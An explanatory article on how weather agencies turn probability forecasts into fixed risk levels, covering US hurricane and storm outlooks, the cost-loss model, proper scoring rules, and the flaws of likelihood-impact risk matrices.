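# Turning probability forecasts into fixed risk levels, and the incentives this creates

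## What does it mean to turn a probability into a risk level?

Agencies that forecast natural hazards usually estimate how likely an event is and then publish a level, which is a word, number or colour from a short ordered list, such as "Enhanced", "Orange" or "High". Developers of advanced AI sort their systems into similar levels, called tiers, though most of these depend on what a system can do rather than how likely harm is. Hurricane forecasting provides a simple example of turning a probability into a level. On the afternoon of 21 July 2025, a weak area of low pressure was moving west across the central tropical Atlantic. The US National Hurricane Center's *Atlantic Tropical Weather Outlook* (Zelinsky, 2025) gave it a 10% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone (the family of storms that includes hurricanes) within seven days and labelled that chance "low".

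The 10% is a probability forecast, so its meaning depends on how the event being forecast is defined. A US rain probability is the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at one measuring point. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, notes that both the public and some forecasters have misunderstood this definition since the 1960s. A US tornado probability is the chance of at least one tornado within 25 miles of a point. The Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Probabilistic Outlook Information* describes the tornado figures as forecasters' own best estimates rather than automatic computer output.

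Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, makes such estimates usable. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about three in ten of those occasions. Nobody can check this on a single day. In 1965, when rain probabilities became an official nationwide product in the US, there was hardly any record to go on. Wilks reconstructs how cautious the meteorologist Edward Epstein was about them. On Epstein's assumptions, a stated 50% was compatible with a real chance anywhere from 20% to 80%. By 1980, half a year of forecasts supplied about 12,000 cases, and Wilks takes the official rain probabilities at face value. But a calibrated forecaster can still be close to useless, for example by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day.

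A risk level, such as "low", is one of a small ordered set of published categories that each stand for a range of forecasts. The National Hurricane Center's *Graphical Tropical Weather Outlook* defines low as 0–30%, medium as 40–60% and high as 70–100%, which leaves no gaps because the forecasters work in steps of ten percentage points. A threshold is the value at which one level changes to the next. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022) use the term "forecast directive" for the written rule that converts the probability forecast into a level.

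Agencies choose their directives and sometimes revise them. In 2009 the National Hurricane Center classed any chance of formation above 50% as "high", so 60% was high. It redefined the levels in 2015, and 60% has been "medium" since. ClickOrlando's *Tropical outlook returns as Atlantic hurricane season nears* (2026) shows medium still ending at 60%. Levels also hide differences in probability. Disturbances with a 10% and a 30% chance are both "low", although the second is three times as likely to develop, while a rise from 30% to 40% changes the word and the colour on the map.

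### What a level can stand for

A level can stand for how likely an event is, how severe it would be, or what people should do about it. The hurricane outlook's levels stand only for the likelihood that a cyclone will form, so a 70% chance is rated "high" whether the result would be a weak tropical storm or a major hurricane.

Warning levels can instead rank severity, with the probability held fixed. Taggart and colleagues sketch a marine wind service with boundaries at 25 knots (strong wind warning), 34 knots (gale warning) and 48 knots (storm warning). The directive is to issue the highest warning for which the chance of winds that strong exceeds a set figure, 30% in their example. If the forecaster puts the chance of winds above 25 knots at 80%, above 34 knots at 45% and above 48 knots at 20%, the result is a gale warning. A skipper who hears it learns how strong the wind may be, but cannot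 tell a 31% chance of a gale from a 95% one.

North American avalanche bulletins combine likelihood, severity and advice in a single number. On Parks Canada's *North American public avalanche danger scale*, level 4 ("High") means that natural avalanches are likely and human-triggered ones very likely. It also means that large avalanches may occur in many areas, or very large ones in specific areas, and that people are advised to stay out of avalanche terrain. *Danger Scale*, a reference entry on the same scale, adds that the danger grows exponentially from one level to the next, so it is a mistake to read level 4 as twice as dangerous as level 2. The US storm outlook combines likelihood and severity by formula. In the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks*, a 30% tornado chance becomes Enhanced, Moderate or High, depending on how intense the forecasters expect any tornadoes to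 be.

A risk level that combines likelihood and size is harder to check than one based on likelihood alone. If hurricane forecasters are calibrated, cyclones should form in 70% to 100% of the cases they call "high", and anyone with the records can count how often they did. A similar count can't show whether an avalanche rating of 4 was right, because that rating covers several combinations of likelihood and size.

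### The cost-loss rule

The standard way to set a threshold starts from a person who must decide whether to protect something from bad weather. Protection costs C. If bad weather arrives and the person has not protected it, the loss is L, which is larger than C. The person believes bad weather has probability p.

With protection, the cost is C whatever happens. Without it, the expected cost is pL: the loss, weighted by its probability. Protection is therefore the cheaper course on average when

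pL > C, that is, when p > C/L.

This is the cost-loss model. Wilks traces it to work by Thompson in 1950, with a similar structure in two papers from 1922. The decision depends on a single number, the ratio of C to L, which depends on the user and not on the atmosphere.

A contractor can cover fresh concrete for $1,000 and would lose $10,000 if rain ruined it. The organiser of an outdoor fair can move everything indoors for $6,000 and would also lose $10,000 to rain. The contractor's threshold is therefore 10% and the organiser's is 60%. On a day with a 30% chance of rain, each faces an expected loss of $3,000 without protection. That is more than the contractor's $1,000 and less than the organiser's $6,000, so on the same forecast the contractor should cover the concrete and the organiser should stay outside.

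Now suppose the agency publishes only "warning" or "no warning", and both people do what the warning implies. We can calculate the average cost to each person from Wilks's hypothetical set of calibrated forecasts. The forecast is 0% on 29% of occasions, 10% on 16%, and so on up to 100% on 2%. Bad weather occurs on 30% of occasions overall. With a warning threshold of 30%, the agency issues warnings on 45% of occasions, and bad weather occurs without a warning on 3.6%. The contractor then pays an average of $450 for protection and loses an average of $360 to bad weather, for a total of $810 per occasion. The other figures are calculated the same way.

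| How the user decides | Contractor (C/L = 10%) | Fair organiser (C/L = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the probability and their own threshold | $710 | $2,615 |
| Follows a warning issued at 30% or above | $810 | $3,060 |
| Follows a warning issued at 50% or above | $1,180 | $2,680 |
| Ignores forecasts and always does the same thing | $1,000 (always protects) | $3,000 (never protects) |

The 30% threshold suits the contractor tolerably well but leaves the organiser worse off than if they ignored the forecasts. Raising it to 50% solves the organiser's problem, but the contractor would then do better to ignore the warnings and cover the concrete every time. These results depend on Wilks's invented forecasts, but the pattern is general. Wilks reports that unless yes-or-no forecasts are perfect, they will always serve some users worse than the event's long-run frequency would. A calibrated probability,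 used well, never does worse than that frequency.

This simple model assumes that protection works completely, that users care only about average cost, and that today's decision doesn't affect tomorrow's. Many real decisions come in sequences, and then even one user's threshold changes. In a model Wilks describes, the rain probability that should trigger irrigation for a lettuce grower depends on the date in the season and the moisture in the soil. These complications further weaken the case for a single public threshold.

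### Why agencies publish levels anyway

Taggart and colleagues, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, accept the broad consensus that forecasts should be probabilistic. They still defend categories for public warnings, icons on a forecast page, and alerts that tell a business to start a specific protective routine, because these need to be simple and trigger clear actions. Levels also help people who don't know their own C and L, a benefit the cost-loss model tends to obscure. The model's rule requires both, and few households have ever worked out either for a flood or a tornado. Someone who reads that travel in avalanche terrain is "not recommended" can act without working them out.

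The drawback is that the agency has made this calculation for everyone. A warning threshold of 25% is exactly right for users whose C/L is 25%, meaning that they treat a missed event as three times as bad as a false alarm. Wilks objects that a forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no forecast in effect makes users' decisions without knowing their circumstances. Taggart and colleagues concede that no directive can maximise the benefit to a mixed audience. They recommend that agencies consult the community and set the threshold using evidence on warning fatigue, tolerance of false alarms and the consequences of misses. They also observe that weather agencies have long chosen how much wind or rain defines each category, but less often choose the probability explicitly. Without a stated probability, forecasters still trade misses against false alarms, but at an unspecified rate.

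Wilks's objection is strongest when people get only the level. The hurricane outlook prints "low" and "10 percent" together, so a ship's captain with an unusual ratio of cost to loss can ignore the word and use the number.

### Scoring an honest probability

A directive takes the forecaster's reported probability as its input, but the forecaster may not report the probability they believe. Whether they do depends partly on how the forecast will be scored. The best-known score is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If the forecaster reports a probability r, the penalty is (r − 1)² when the event happens and r² when it does not. The Brier score is the average penalty over all forecasts, so a lower score is better.

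Suppose that the forecaster believes the probability is p and considers reporting some other number r. By the forecaster's own lights the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on r. The other term, (r − p)², is the extra penalty for reporting something other than p. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise.

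A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report their true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest report is the only one that achieves the best expected score. The Brier score meets this stricter test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, consider a plausible alternative that fails it, a linear score in which the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports 60% expects a penalty of 0.48, but reporting 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.40. Under the linear score, forecasters always minimize their expected penalty by exaggerating to 0% or 100%, unless they believe exactly 50%, in which case every report has the same expected penalty.

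In meteorology, a forecaster hedges whenever the probability they issue differs from the one they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson attribute this definition to a short note on probability forecasts and "hedging" that Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein published in 1967. Wilson and Ebert credit it jointly to that note and a 1978 paper by Murphy, and give the example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% but issues 20%. The definition doesn't include motive, though the usual suspicion is that the forecaster wants a better score or a better reception. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, treats the match between judgement and forecast as a form of goodness separate from accuracy and usefulness.

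Murphy and Epstein's definition of hedging is nearly the reverse of the everyday one. In ordinary speech, someone who says "50%" instead of "yes" is hedging. Under their definition, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% but feels obliged to say "yes" rather than report that number is hedging. Issuing a risk level need not involve hedging in this sense, provided that the forecaster applies the directive to an honest probability.

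The Brier score penalizes large hedges much more than small ones, because the extra expected penalty is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster believes and the one they report. Wilson and Ebert's forecaster, who believes 50% and reports 20%, raises the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.34. A hurricane forecaster who believes 60% and reports 70% raises it only from 0.24 to 0.25, but that report moves the published level from medium to high.

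## How does the US storm outlook turn probabilities into five levels?

The directive for the US severe thunderstorm outlook is more complicated than the one for the hurricane outlook. The Storm Prediction Center, a National Weather Service office in Norman, Oklahoma, issues this "convective outlook" every day for the continental United States. It covers storms that produce tornadoes, hail at least an inch across or gusts of at least 58 mph. Its levels, numbered 1 to 5, are Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. By the center's count, some part of the country reaches Slight or higher on about 200 days a year, Enhanced or higher on 80 to 85, Moderate or higher on about 14, and High on two or three.

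### From contours to levels

Forecasters draw probability contours on a map. For tornadoes, they can draw only the 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60% contours. Each figure is the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of a point. For today and tomorrow (Days 1 and 2), they draw separate maps for tornadoes, wind and hail, and for Day 3 they draw a single map for all three hazards. A table then converts each probability into a level. If the hazards lead to different levels, the highest one applies, according to Weather Underground.

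According to *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022), the Day 3 outlook for 15 December 2021 gave only a 5% chance of severe weather. By Day 1, forecasters had drawn a 45% area for damaging wind, with a large zone marked for especially strong gusts, and a 10% area for tornadoes. Under the table then in force, the wind forecast was Moderate and the tornado forecast was Enhanced, so the published level was the higher of the two, Moderate. Someone who heard only "Moderate" could not tell that the wind forecast had determined the level.

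The same percentage can give different levels for different hazards. With no sign of unusual intensity, a 15% chance of a tornado is Enhanced, while a 15% chance of severe hail or wind is Slight. Tornadoes are much rarer than severe hail or wind. Even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country, the normal daily chance peaks at slightly above 2% during the year, so a 15% forecast is roughly seven times that peak.

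Each contour on the map is labelled with a single probability but covers a range. *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* treats the area between the 15% contour and the next one, 30%, as a 15–30% forecast, although the Storm Prediction Center's introduction to the maps describes the 15% contour as enclosing places where the probability is 15%. A contributor called "Rich T." described the same use of ranges in *SPC Outlook Percentages To Change 2-14* (2006), a thread on the storm-chasing forum Stormtrack. If storms have a 10% chance of forming and, once formed, an 80% chance of being severe, the chance of severe weather is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, and the forecaster draws a 5% area. The forecaster draws the same area if storms have an 80% chance of forming but only a 10% chance of then being severe.

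The outlook discards information when the forecaster rounds a probability down to a contour, and again when the table groups contours into levels. Choosing a contour therefore often means choosing a level. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a tornado near Tulsa is about 14%, with no sign of unusual intensity. Tulsa is under a Slight risk if the forecaster draws the 15% contour just short of the city, and an Enhanced risk if the contour just includes the city.

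### How the levels came to depend on probabilities

For most of the outlook's history, forecasters had no such table. Krocak, Ernst and colleagues (2021), in *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook*, trace the product back to 1955. The outlook began with Moderate and High areas, and Slight was added in 1974. Forecasters chose among them by judging how widespread and intense the storms would be.

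By 2002 the levels were defined by expected counts of reports. A guide by three of the center's staff, Edwards, Imy and Goss (2002), lists the counts for an area of about 50,000 square miles, roughly Oklahoma without its panhandle. Slight meant three to five tornadoes, or 5 to 29 reports of large hail or of damaging wind. Moderate meant 6 to 19 tornadoes, or at least 30 reports of hail or wind. High meant at least 20 tornadoes, two or more of them rated F3 or stronger on the Fujita damage scale, or an extreme windstorm. The numbers were scaled in proportion to the area. The same expected count could come with different degrees of certainty, since a forecaster might be confident of ten tornadoes, or might expect ten on average because the day could bring thirty or none.

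Probability maps were already available by then. NOAA (2001), the weather service's parent agency, announced them in March 2001. At first they accompanied the levels without determining them, so the two could give different impressions. The Storm Prediction Center illustrated this with an outlook from May 1999 in which a large Moderate area covered the central Plains. The highest probabilities of tornadoes and large hail were in western Iowa and northern Missouri, but a reader might have assumed that the danger was greatest in the middle of the Moderate area. The center also warned that the similar colours for "15%" and "Slight" were a coincidence.

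The center tied the levels to the probabilities in 2003, using "practically perfect forecasts". These are maps made after the event from the day's reports of tornadoes, hail and wind, and they estimate the outlook that an ideal forecaster would have drawn. Smoothing the reports produces areas of higher and lower probability, so the maps use the same units as a real outlook. Krocak and colleagues say that the center used these maps and advice from veteran forecasters to decide which probabilities should correspond to Slight, Moderate and High. Their account relies on a personal communication from Patrick Marsh, a co-author who works at the center, and it doesn't describe the matching in detail. It also mentions no estimate of users' losses from false alarms and missed events. On this account, the thresholds reflected what experienced forecasters already meant by the words and did not come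 from a cost-loss calculation.

An early version of the table appears in the Storm Prediction Center's *Day 1, 2 and 3 Convective Outlooks*. A 5% chance of a tornado was Slight, 15% was Moderate, and 25% to 45% was High. A 2% chance had no level and was marked "See Text" on the map, which referred readers to the written discussion.

It is hard to say whether tying the levels to probabilities made them more accurate. Krocak and colleagues summarise studies that judged old outlooks against practically perfect forecasts and found that false alarms had fallen since 1973 while the probability of detection had stayed the same. Hitchens and Brooks (2014), who study the Slight areas, describe earlier work that found little or no skill in the first two decades of the record and steady improvement afterwards. Krocak and colleagues date the improvement from the mid-1990s, several years before the levels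 were tied to probabilities, so that change can't have started it.

The Storm Prediction Center next revised the contours on 14 February 2006, according to its news archive. Posters in Mike's thread said the center replaced the 25% and 35% contours with a single one at 30%, and added 10% for tornadoes and 60% at the top. Krocak and colleagues overlook this when they write that the probabilistic forecasts had not changed since 2003. A poster in another Stormtrack thread, *SPC's First Use of New Svr Wx Probabilities* (2006), recalled that the center wanted to allow for a growing number of storm reports. Another predicted fewer Moderate risks than in 2005. Forum posts are weak evidence of an agency's reasons, but the growth in reports is a real problem because forecasters check these probabilities against reports. If more people report hail, the chance of a report goes up even when the weather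 is the same, and an unchanged table would then assign higher levels.

### Five levels in 2014

By the early 2010s, the Slight category covered too wide a range of days. Russell Schneider, the center's director, told Claims Journal in early 2014 that some Slight days were "really quite active" and could bring strong tornadoes. He cited a storm that struck near Hattiesburg, Mississippi, on a Slight day the previous February, and he thought a higher label would have described that day better.

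Emergency managers were partly responsible for the change. Krocak and colleagues report that the managers wanted the main map to show the different probabilities that Slight had lumped together. They wanted Moderate and High to stay the same, because those levels triggered many of their decisions before a storm. David Maxwell, who ran emergency management in Arkansas, told Claims Journal that he began paying attention at Slight and was holding conference calls with county officials by the time a Moderate or High risk approached. Moving those thresholds would have changed when existing plans took effect.

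The center therefore left the criteria for Moderate and High alone and divided the lower end. Marginal replaced "See Text", and Enhanced took the upper part of Slight, as the National Weather Service (2014) announced on 22 October. The center had first proposed the name "Enhanced Slight". Krocak and colleagues say that the center's online survey did not conclusively show that users could interpret the new scale, but the center adopted it anyway and shortened the name to "Enhanced". As a result, many members of the public get the order of the names wrong and tend to rank Enhanced above Moderate.

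### Adding intensity in 2026

From 2014 to early 2026, a tornado forecast consisted of a probability and sometimes a hatched area. Hatching meant at least a 10% chance of a "significant" tornado within 25 miles, defined as EF2 or stronger on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which rates tornado damage from EF0 to EF5. Bentley describes two problems with this rule in *Adding Intensity Information to SPC Outlooks*. Hatching did not distinguish an EF2 tornado from an EF5. Forecasters also could not use it where the chance of any tornado was below 10%, since a significant tornado can't be more likely than a tornado of any strength.

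The arithmetic was awkward above 10% too. If the chance of a tornado is exactly 10% and the chance of a significant one is also 10%, every tornado would have to be significant. In Bentley's figures, about 15% of tornadoes normally reach EF2, rising to nearly 40% in the most extreme conditions. If we treat each event as a single tornado and assume a 40% share, a 10% chance of a significant tornado requires a 25% chance of any tornado. The old hatched areas also failed to match their definition in practice. *Conditional Intensity Forecast Verification Using Significant Severe Local Storm Reports*, by Vancil, Jirak and Karstens, mentions earlier research at the center which found that the areas "were not verifying uniformly as defined".

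In March 2026 the center replaced hatching with conditional intensity groups, which it also calls intensity levels and which are separate from the five risk levels. An intensity group shows how strong a tornado is likely to be if one occurs. Forecasters choose the group based on the storm environment and the type of storm they expect. Where they draw no group, most tornadoes should be EF0 or EF1. Groups 1, 2 and 3 correspond to a "reasonable max" of EF2, EF3 and EF4. This is a guide to the strongest tornado to plan for, but a stronger one is possible. Bentley puts the likelihood of an EF3 or stronger tornado at 5.5 times the baseline in group 1 and 11 times in group 2.

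The table below gives the old and new rules for tornadoes, as Bentley presents them. "Not used" marks combinations that forecasters do not issue.

| Chance of a tornado | Old: no hatching | Old: hatching | New: no group | New: group 1 | New: group 2 | New: group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | High | High | Enhanced | High | High | High |
| 45% | High | High | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
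| 30% | Moderate | High | Enhanced | Moderate | High | High |
| 15% | Enhanced | Moderate | Enhanced | Enhanced | Moderate | Moderate |
| 10% | Enhanced | Enhanced | Slight | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| 5% | Slight | not used | Slight | Slight | Enhanced | not used |
| 2% | Marginal | not used | Marginal | Marginal | Slight | not used |

A 45% chance of a tornado, with nothing to suggest that it would be strong, was High in the old table and is Enhanced in the new one, two levels lower. Bentley asks in the notes whether 45% coverage of mostly weak tornadoes deserved the top level. A 10% chance with no intensity group has also fallen, from Enhanced to Slight.

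Under the old rule, a 5% chance was always Slight, because forecasters could not add hatching below 10%. With group 2, it is now Enhanced. The National Weather Service (2026) says this change is meant for days when forecasters expect only one or two storms but those storms could be extreme.

The tables for wind and hail changed similarly. A 30% chance of severe wind with no sign of unusual intensity used to be Enhanced and is now Slight. Forecasters can now also draw wind contours at 75% and 90%. The 45% wind forecast of December 2021 would now be Enhanced, Moderate or High, depending on whether the forecasters drew group 1, 2 or 3.

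The outlooks for Days 4 to 8 use only 15% and 30% contours, which the Storm Prediction Center still describes as equivalent to Slight and Enhanced. But in the new Day 3 table, a 30% chance with no intensity group is Slight. A 30% forecast could therefore drop from Enhanced to Slight overnight, as Day 4 becomes Day 3, even if the forecasters' opinion hasn't changed.

Forecasters can now change the risk level by changing either the probability contour or the intensity group. In the new tornado table, moving up one contour changes the level in 11 of the 22 possible steps, and moving up one intensity group changes it in 9 of 19. At a 60% probability, adding intensity group 1 raises the level from Enhanced straight to High.

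### Does Enhanced still mean the same thing?

Bentley promises in his slides that an "ENH in 2025 will be an ENH in 2026", and adds in his notes that the frequency of each level should stay the same. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026) likewise said that the 1-to-5 scale "is not changing". Newser's *Weather Service Has Updated How It's IDing Storms* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, said instead that the categories would stay but forecasters would assign them differently.

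Newser's description fits the tables better. The levels have the same names, colours and order, but the rule for assigning them is different. In 2025, an Enhanced risk based on tornadoes alone meant a probability of at least 10% and less than 30%. In 2026, it can mean anything from 5% to more than 60%. Bentley himself counts three combinations that gave Enhanced under the old tornado table and nine under the new one.

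The promise could still hold, because the old "no hatching" column is not quite the same as the new "no group" column. At a 10% chance of a tornado, hatching required nearly every tornado to be significant, so many days with a real threat of strong tornadoes must have gone without it. Under the new rule, such days can get an intensity group and stay Enhanced, while 10% days when only weak tornadoes are expected fall to Slight. An unhatched 45% forecast might now be in group 1, which makes it Moderate. If enough 5% days move up to replace the 10% days that move down, the number of Enhanced days could stay about the same.

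But an unchanged total would not help someone whose plan depends on a particular probability. Krocak and colleagues cite a survey in which emergency managers generally took protective action once their area was under an Enhanced risk. A county that does this will now act on some forecasts of 5% that it used to ignore, and will no longer act on some forecasts of 10% that used to trigger its plan. That may well be an improvement if the plan is meant for strong tornadoes. This time the center also changed the top of the scale, which it had deliberately left alone in 2014.

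No assessment of the first season under the new tables seems to have appeared yet. Comparing the number of Enhanced days with the earlier average of 80 to 85 a year would be a simple start, but it would test only the claim about frequency. The available evidence is about whether forecasters can tell intense days from ordinary ones. The center tried out the idea in a research exercise in 2019, and its forecasters began making experimental intensity forecasts in November 2021.

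Vancil and colleagues checked the forecasts from the first seven months of this trial, which used two intensity categories instead of three. The areas that forecasters had marked for higher intensity contained nearly 70% of significant tornadoes and about 40% of weaker ones. For wind, the ratio of significant to ordinary reports rose from about 15% in the lowest category to as much as 70% in the highest. These results suggest skill, but the wind figures depend heavily on two well-forecast derechos (long-lived windstorms), and forecasters drew the top tornado category on three days at most. The National Weather Service says that more than four years of trials have since demonstrated skill. That supports adding the intensity information to the maps, but whether 5% with group 2 belongs at the same level as 30% with no group depends on how much harm each would do.

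The 2026 change also lets some users use probabilities directly instead of the levels. *Service Change Notice 26-11* (Bunting, 2026) lists new data files with continuous probabilities for tornadoes at each strength from EF0 to EF4, and for various hail sizes and wind speeds. A utility or large hospital with the staff to process these files can set its own threshold for an EF3 tornado. Most people will still see the contours and the five levels.

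### The same words for rain

The Weather Prediction Center, another National Weather Service office, uses similar words in its *Excessive Rainfall Outlook*, which gives the probability that rainfall will exceed "flash flood guidance" within 25 miles of a point. The National Weather Service's *Storm Prediction Center Severe Risk Categories* defines this guidance as the amount of rain, over one, three or six hours, expected to fill rivers and streams to the top of their banks. It also warns that the rainfall outlook's percentages are very different from those in the storm outlook.

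In 2020, the Weather Prediction Center's excessive rainfall outlook defined Marginal as 5–10%, Slight as 10–20%, Moderate as 20–50% and High as above 50%. The bands come from a presentation by the center (2020), and the names from *Applying the WPC Excessive Rainfall Outlooks in Decision Support* by Burke, Carbin and colleagues. The rain outlook had no Enhanced level, so Moderate was the third of four levels for rain and the fourth of five for storms. A 30% chance of excessive rain was Moderate, whereas a 30% chance of severe hail is now Slight unless forecasters add an intensity group.

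The rainfall thresholds have changed much more than the storm thresholds. The Weather Prediction Center's *About the Excessive Rainfall Forecast* lists the bands adopted in June 2006 as 5–10% for Slight, 10–15% for Moderate and above 15% for High. The center chose them after studying how often rainfall had exceeded the guidance at each level. A 16% chance of excessive rain was High under the 2006 bands but Slight under the 2020 bands.

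## What goes wrong when likelihood and severity are combined in a matrix?

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a level to each combination of likelihood and severity. The 2026 tables for the US storm outlook do this with the likelihood of a tornado and its expected strength. The UK's national weather service, the Met Office, uses a matrix of likelihood and impact for every public weather warning.

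### How one tick becomes a colour

Until 2011, the Met Office issued a warning when it expected the weather to pass a threshold. Since then it has based warnings on impacts, according to its *How are weather warnings categorised?* Forecasters judge what the weather could do to people and property and how likely that is, then tick the matching cell in a four-by-four grid. The warning takes the colour of that cell (Yellow, Amber or Red).

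In the Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?*, "moderate" impacts from rain include some flooded homes and longer journeys. "Significant" impacts include danger to life from fast or deep water, and "extreme" impacts include widespread flooding that could cut communities off for several days. The lowest level, "minor", doesn't lead to a warning.

Flood forecasters in England and Wales use a closely related matrix. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a user guide to their daily forecast, gave this version in April 2026:

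| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ("expected") | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium ("probable") | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low ("possible") | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low ("possible but not expected") | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

Five cells in the matrix are Yellow, so people can't tell from the word "Yellow" alone which combination of likelihood and severity the forecasters mean. One Yellow cell is for a medium likelihood of minor flooding, which might affect a few roads and individual properties. Another is for a very low likelihood of severe flooding, which could cut off whole communities and make buildings collapse. A driver choosing a route cares mostly about the minor flooding, while a hospital deciding whether to clear its ground floor cares about the severe flooding.

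The Flood Forecasting Centre says that situations with the same colour might call for different responses, and tells users to look at the likelihood and impact rather than the colour. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* explains that many Yellow warnings mean a high likelihood of moderate disruption, while others mean a much lower likelihood of far worse disruption. It advises readers to check which box in the matrix has the tick.

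But people who get their warnings through an app may never see the tick. The Met Office's (2026) style guide for developers makes the matrix optional. Apps that send notifications must send them for all Amber and Red warnings, but can leave out Yellow ones. They must also notify users when a Yellow warning becomes Amber, but don't have to when its likelihood rises and it stays Yellow. Even showing people the matrix may not be enough. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which risk matrices were not always better than text.

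The UK agencies introduced a shared matrix in October 2026. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales*, explain that agencies had been using similar matrices in different ways, and that events such as Storm Bert had shown the need for consistent messages. The Met Office calls the change to its matrix slight, but the impact levels have new names. "Minor" was the second of four levels in the April flood matrix and could produce a Yellow. It is now the lowest level in the Met Office's tables.

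### Cox's objection

The Met Office style guide also gives developers a rule for ordering warnings that overlap on a map, first by colour, then by impact, then by likelihood. A Yellow warning for a very low likelihood of the highest impact therefore comes before a Yellow warning for a low likelihood of the next-highest impact. The convention is workable, but the matrix doesn't show that the first risk is larger.

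Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared the ratings in risk matrices with a quantitative measure of risk. He showed that a matrix can give the same rating to very unequal risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Organisations were already using matrices for terrorism, road building and climate change, but Cox noted that little rigorous research had tested whether they improved decisions. More recent proposals apply them to AI.

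An invented example shows both faults if we measure risk by expected loss. Suppose a 10–40% chance counts as "possible", a loss of £1–10 million as "moderate" and a loss of £10–100 million as "severe". The matrix rates a possible moderate loss Yellow and a possible severe loss Orange.

| Hazard | Chance | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 39% | £9 million | Yellow | £3.51 million |
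| Warehouse fire | 11% | £11 million | Orange | £1.21 million |
| River flood | 39% | £90 million | Orange | £35.1 million |

The fire and the flood are both Orange, although the flood's expected loss is 29 times as large. The burst pipe has a lower rating than the fire, although its expected loss is nearly three times as large. If the fire and the burst pipe cost the same to prevent, and a company could afford to prevent only one, following the matrix would lead it to prevent the fire, which has the smaller expected loss.

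Redrawing the boundaries would not solve the problem. The matrix puts the burst pipe and the fire in different severity bands because their losses fall on opposite sides of the £10 million line, even though the losses are nearly equal. It also puts them in the same likelihood band, even though one is more than three times as likely as the other. The same can happen along any line between two cells of different colours. Narrower bands make these errors smaller, but any matrix will still have some.

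Cox also worked out what a matrix needs for its ranking to agree at least roughly with the quantitative one. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the result for project managers. One modest requirement is that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A top-category cell then can't share an edge with a bottom-category cell, because a reversal like the one between the pipe and the fire could occur across that edge. The April flood matrix meets this condition, since its only Red cell borders Amber cells. Reversals between neighbouring colours, such as Yellow and Amber, are still possible.

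These reversals can happen with real standards too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a US military safety standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Cox found that matrices do worst when likelier hazards tend to be less severe, and that they can then be worse than choosing at random. Weather often follows this pattern, since moderate rain is much more common than extreme rain.

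How much this matters for weather warnings depends on whether an agency intends its colours to rank expected losses. A company needs such a ranking to decide which hazard to fix first, but a warning service mainly has to decide whether the danger is great enough to tell people to act, and it could do that well without ranking expected losses correctly.

### A worse forecast with no warning

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe a fault that matters even for a service with this more limited aim. Their main example is an imagined warning service for heavy 24-hour rainfall in Sydney. Suppose the service treats moderate rain (100–150 mm), severe rain (150–200 mm) and extreme rain (above 200 mm) as separate categories, and that a chance below 10% in a category never triggers a warning.

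One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. All three figures are below 10%, so there is no warning. A second forecast gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, which produces a Yellow warning. Yet the first forecast implies a 27% chance of more than 100 mm of rain, compared with 11% for the second, and an 18% chance of more than 150 mm, compared with zero.

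The 9-9-9 forecast gets no warning because the matrix divides a 27% chance of dangerous rain into three parts that are each too small to trigger one. Adding severity categories makes this worse. With five categories at 9% each, a 45% chance of dangerous rain would produce no warning. A warning could also disappear as the outlook worsened. If the 11-0-0 forecast became 9-9-0, the Yellow warning would end even though the total chance of dangerous rain had risen from 11% to 18%.

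Taggart and Wilke fix this by nesting the categories, so that "moderate" becomes "moderate or worse" and "severe" becomes "severe or worse". The forecaster must choose a likelihood for each of these categories, which means ticking one cell in every column. The service then issues the highest level among the ticked cells. Their rules for Sydney are as follows:

| Chance | More than 100 mm | More than 150 mm | More than 200 mm |
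|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Orange | Red | Red |
| 40% to just under 70% | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| 10% to just under 40% | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Under 10% | No warning | No warning | No warning |

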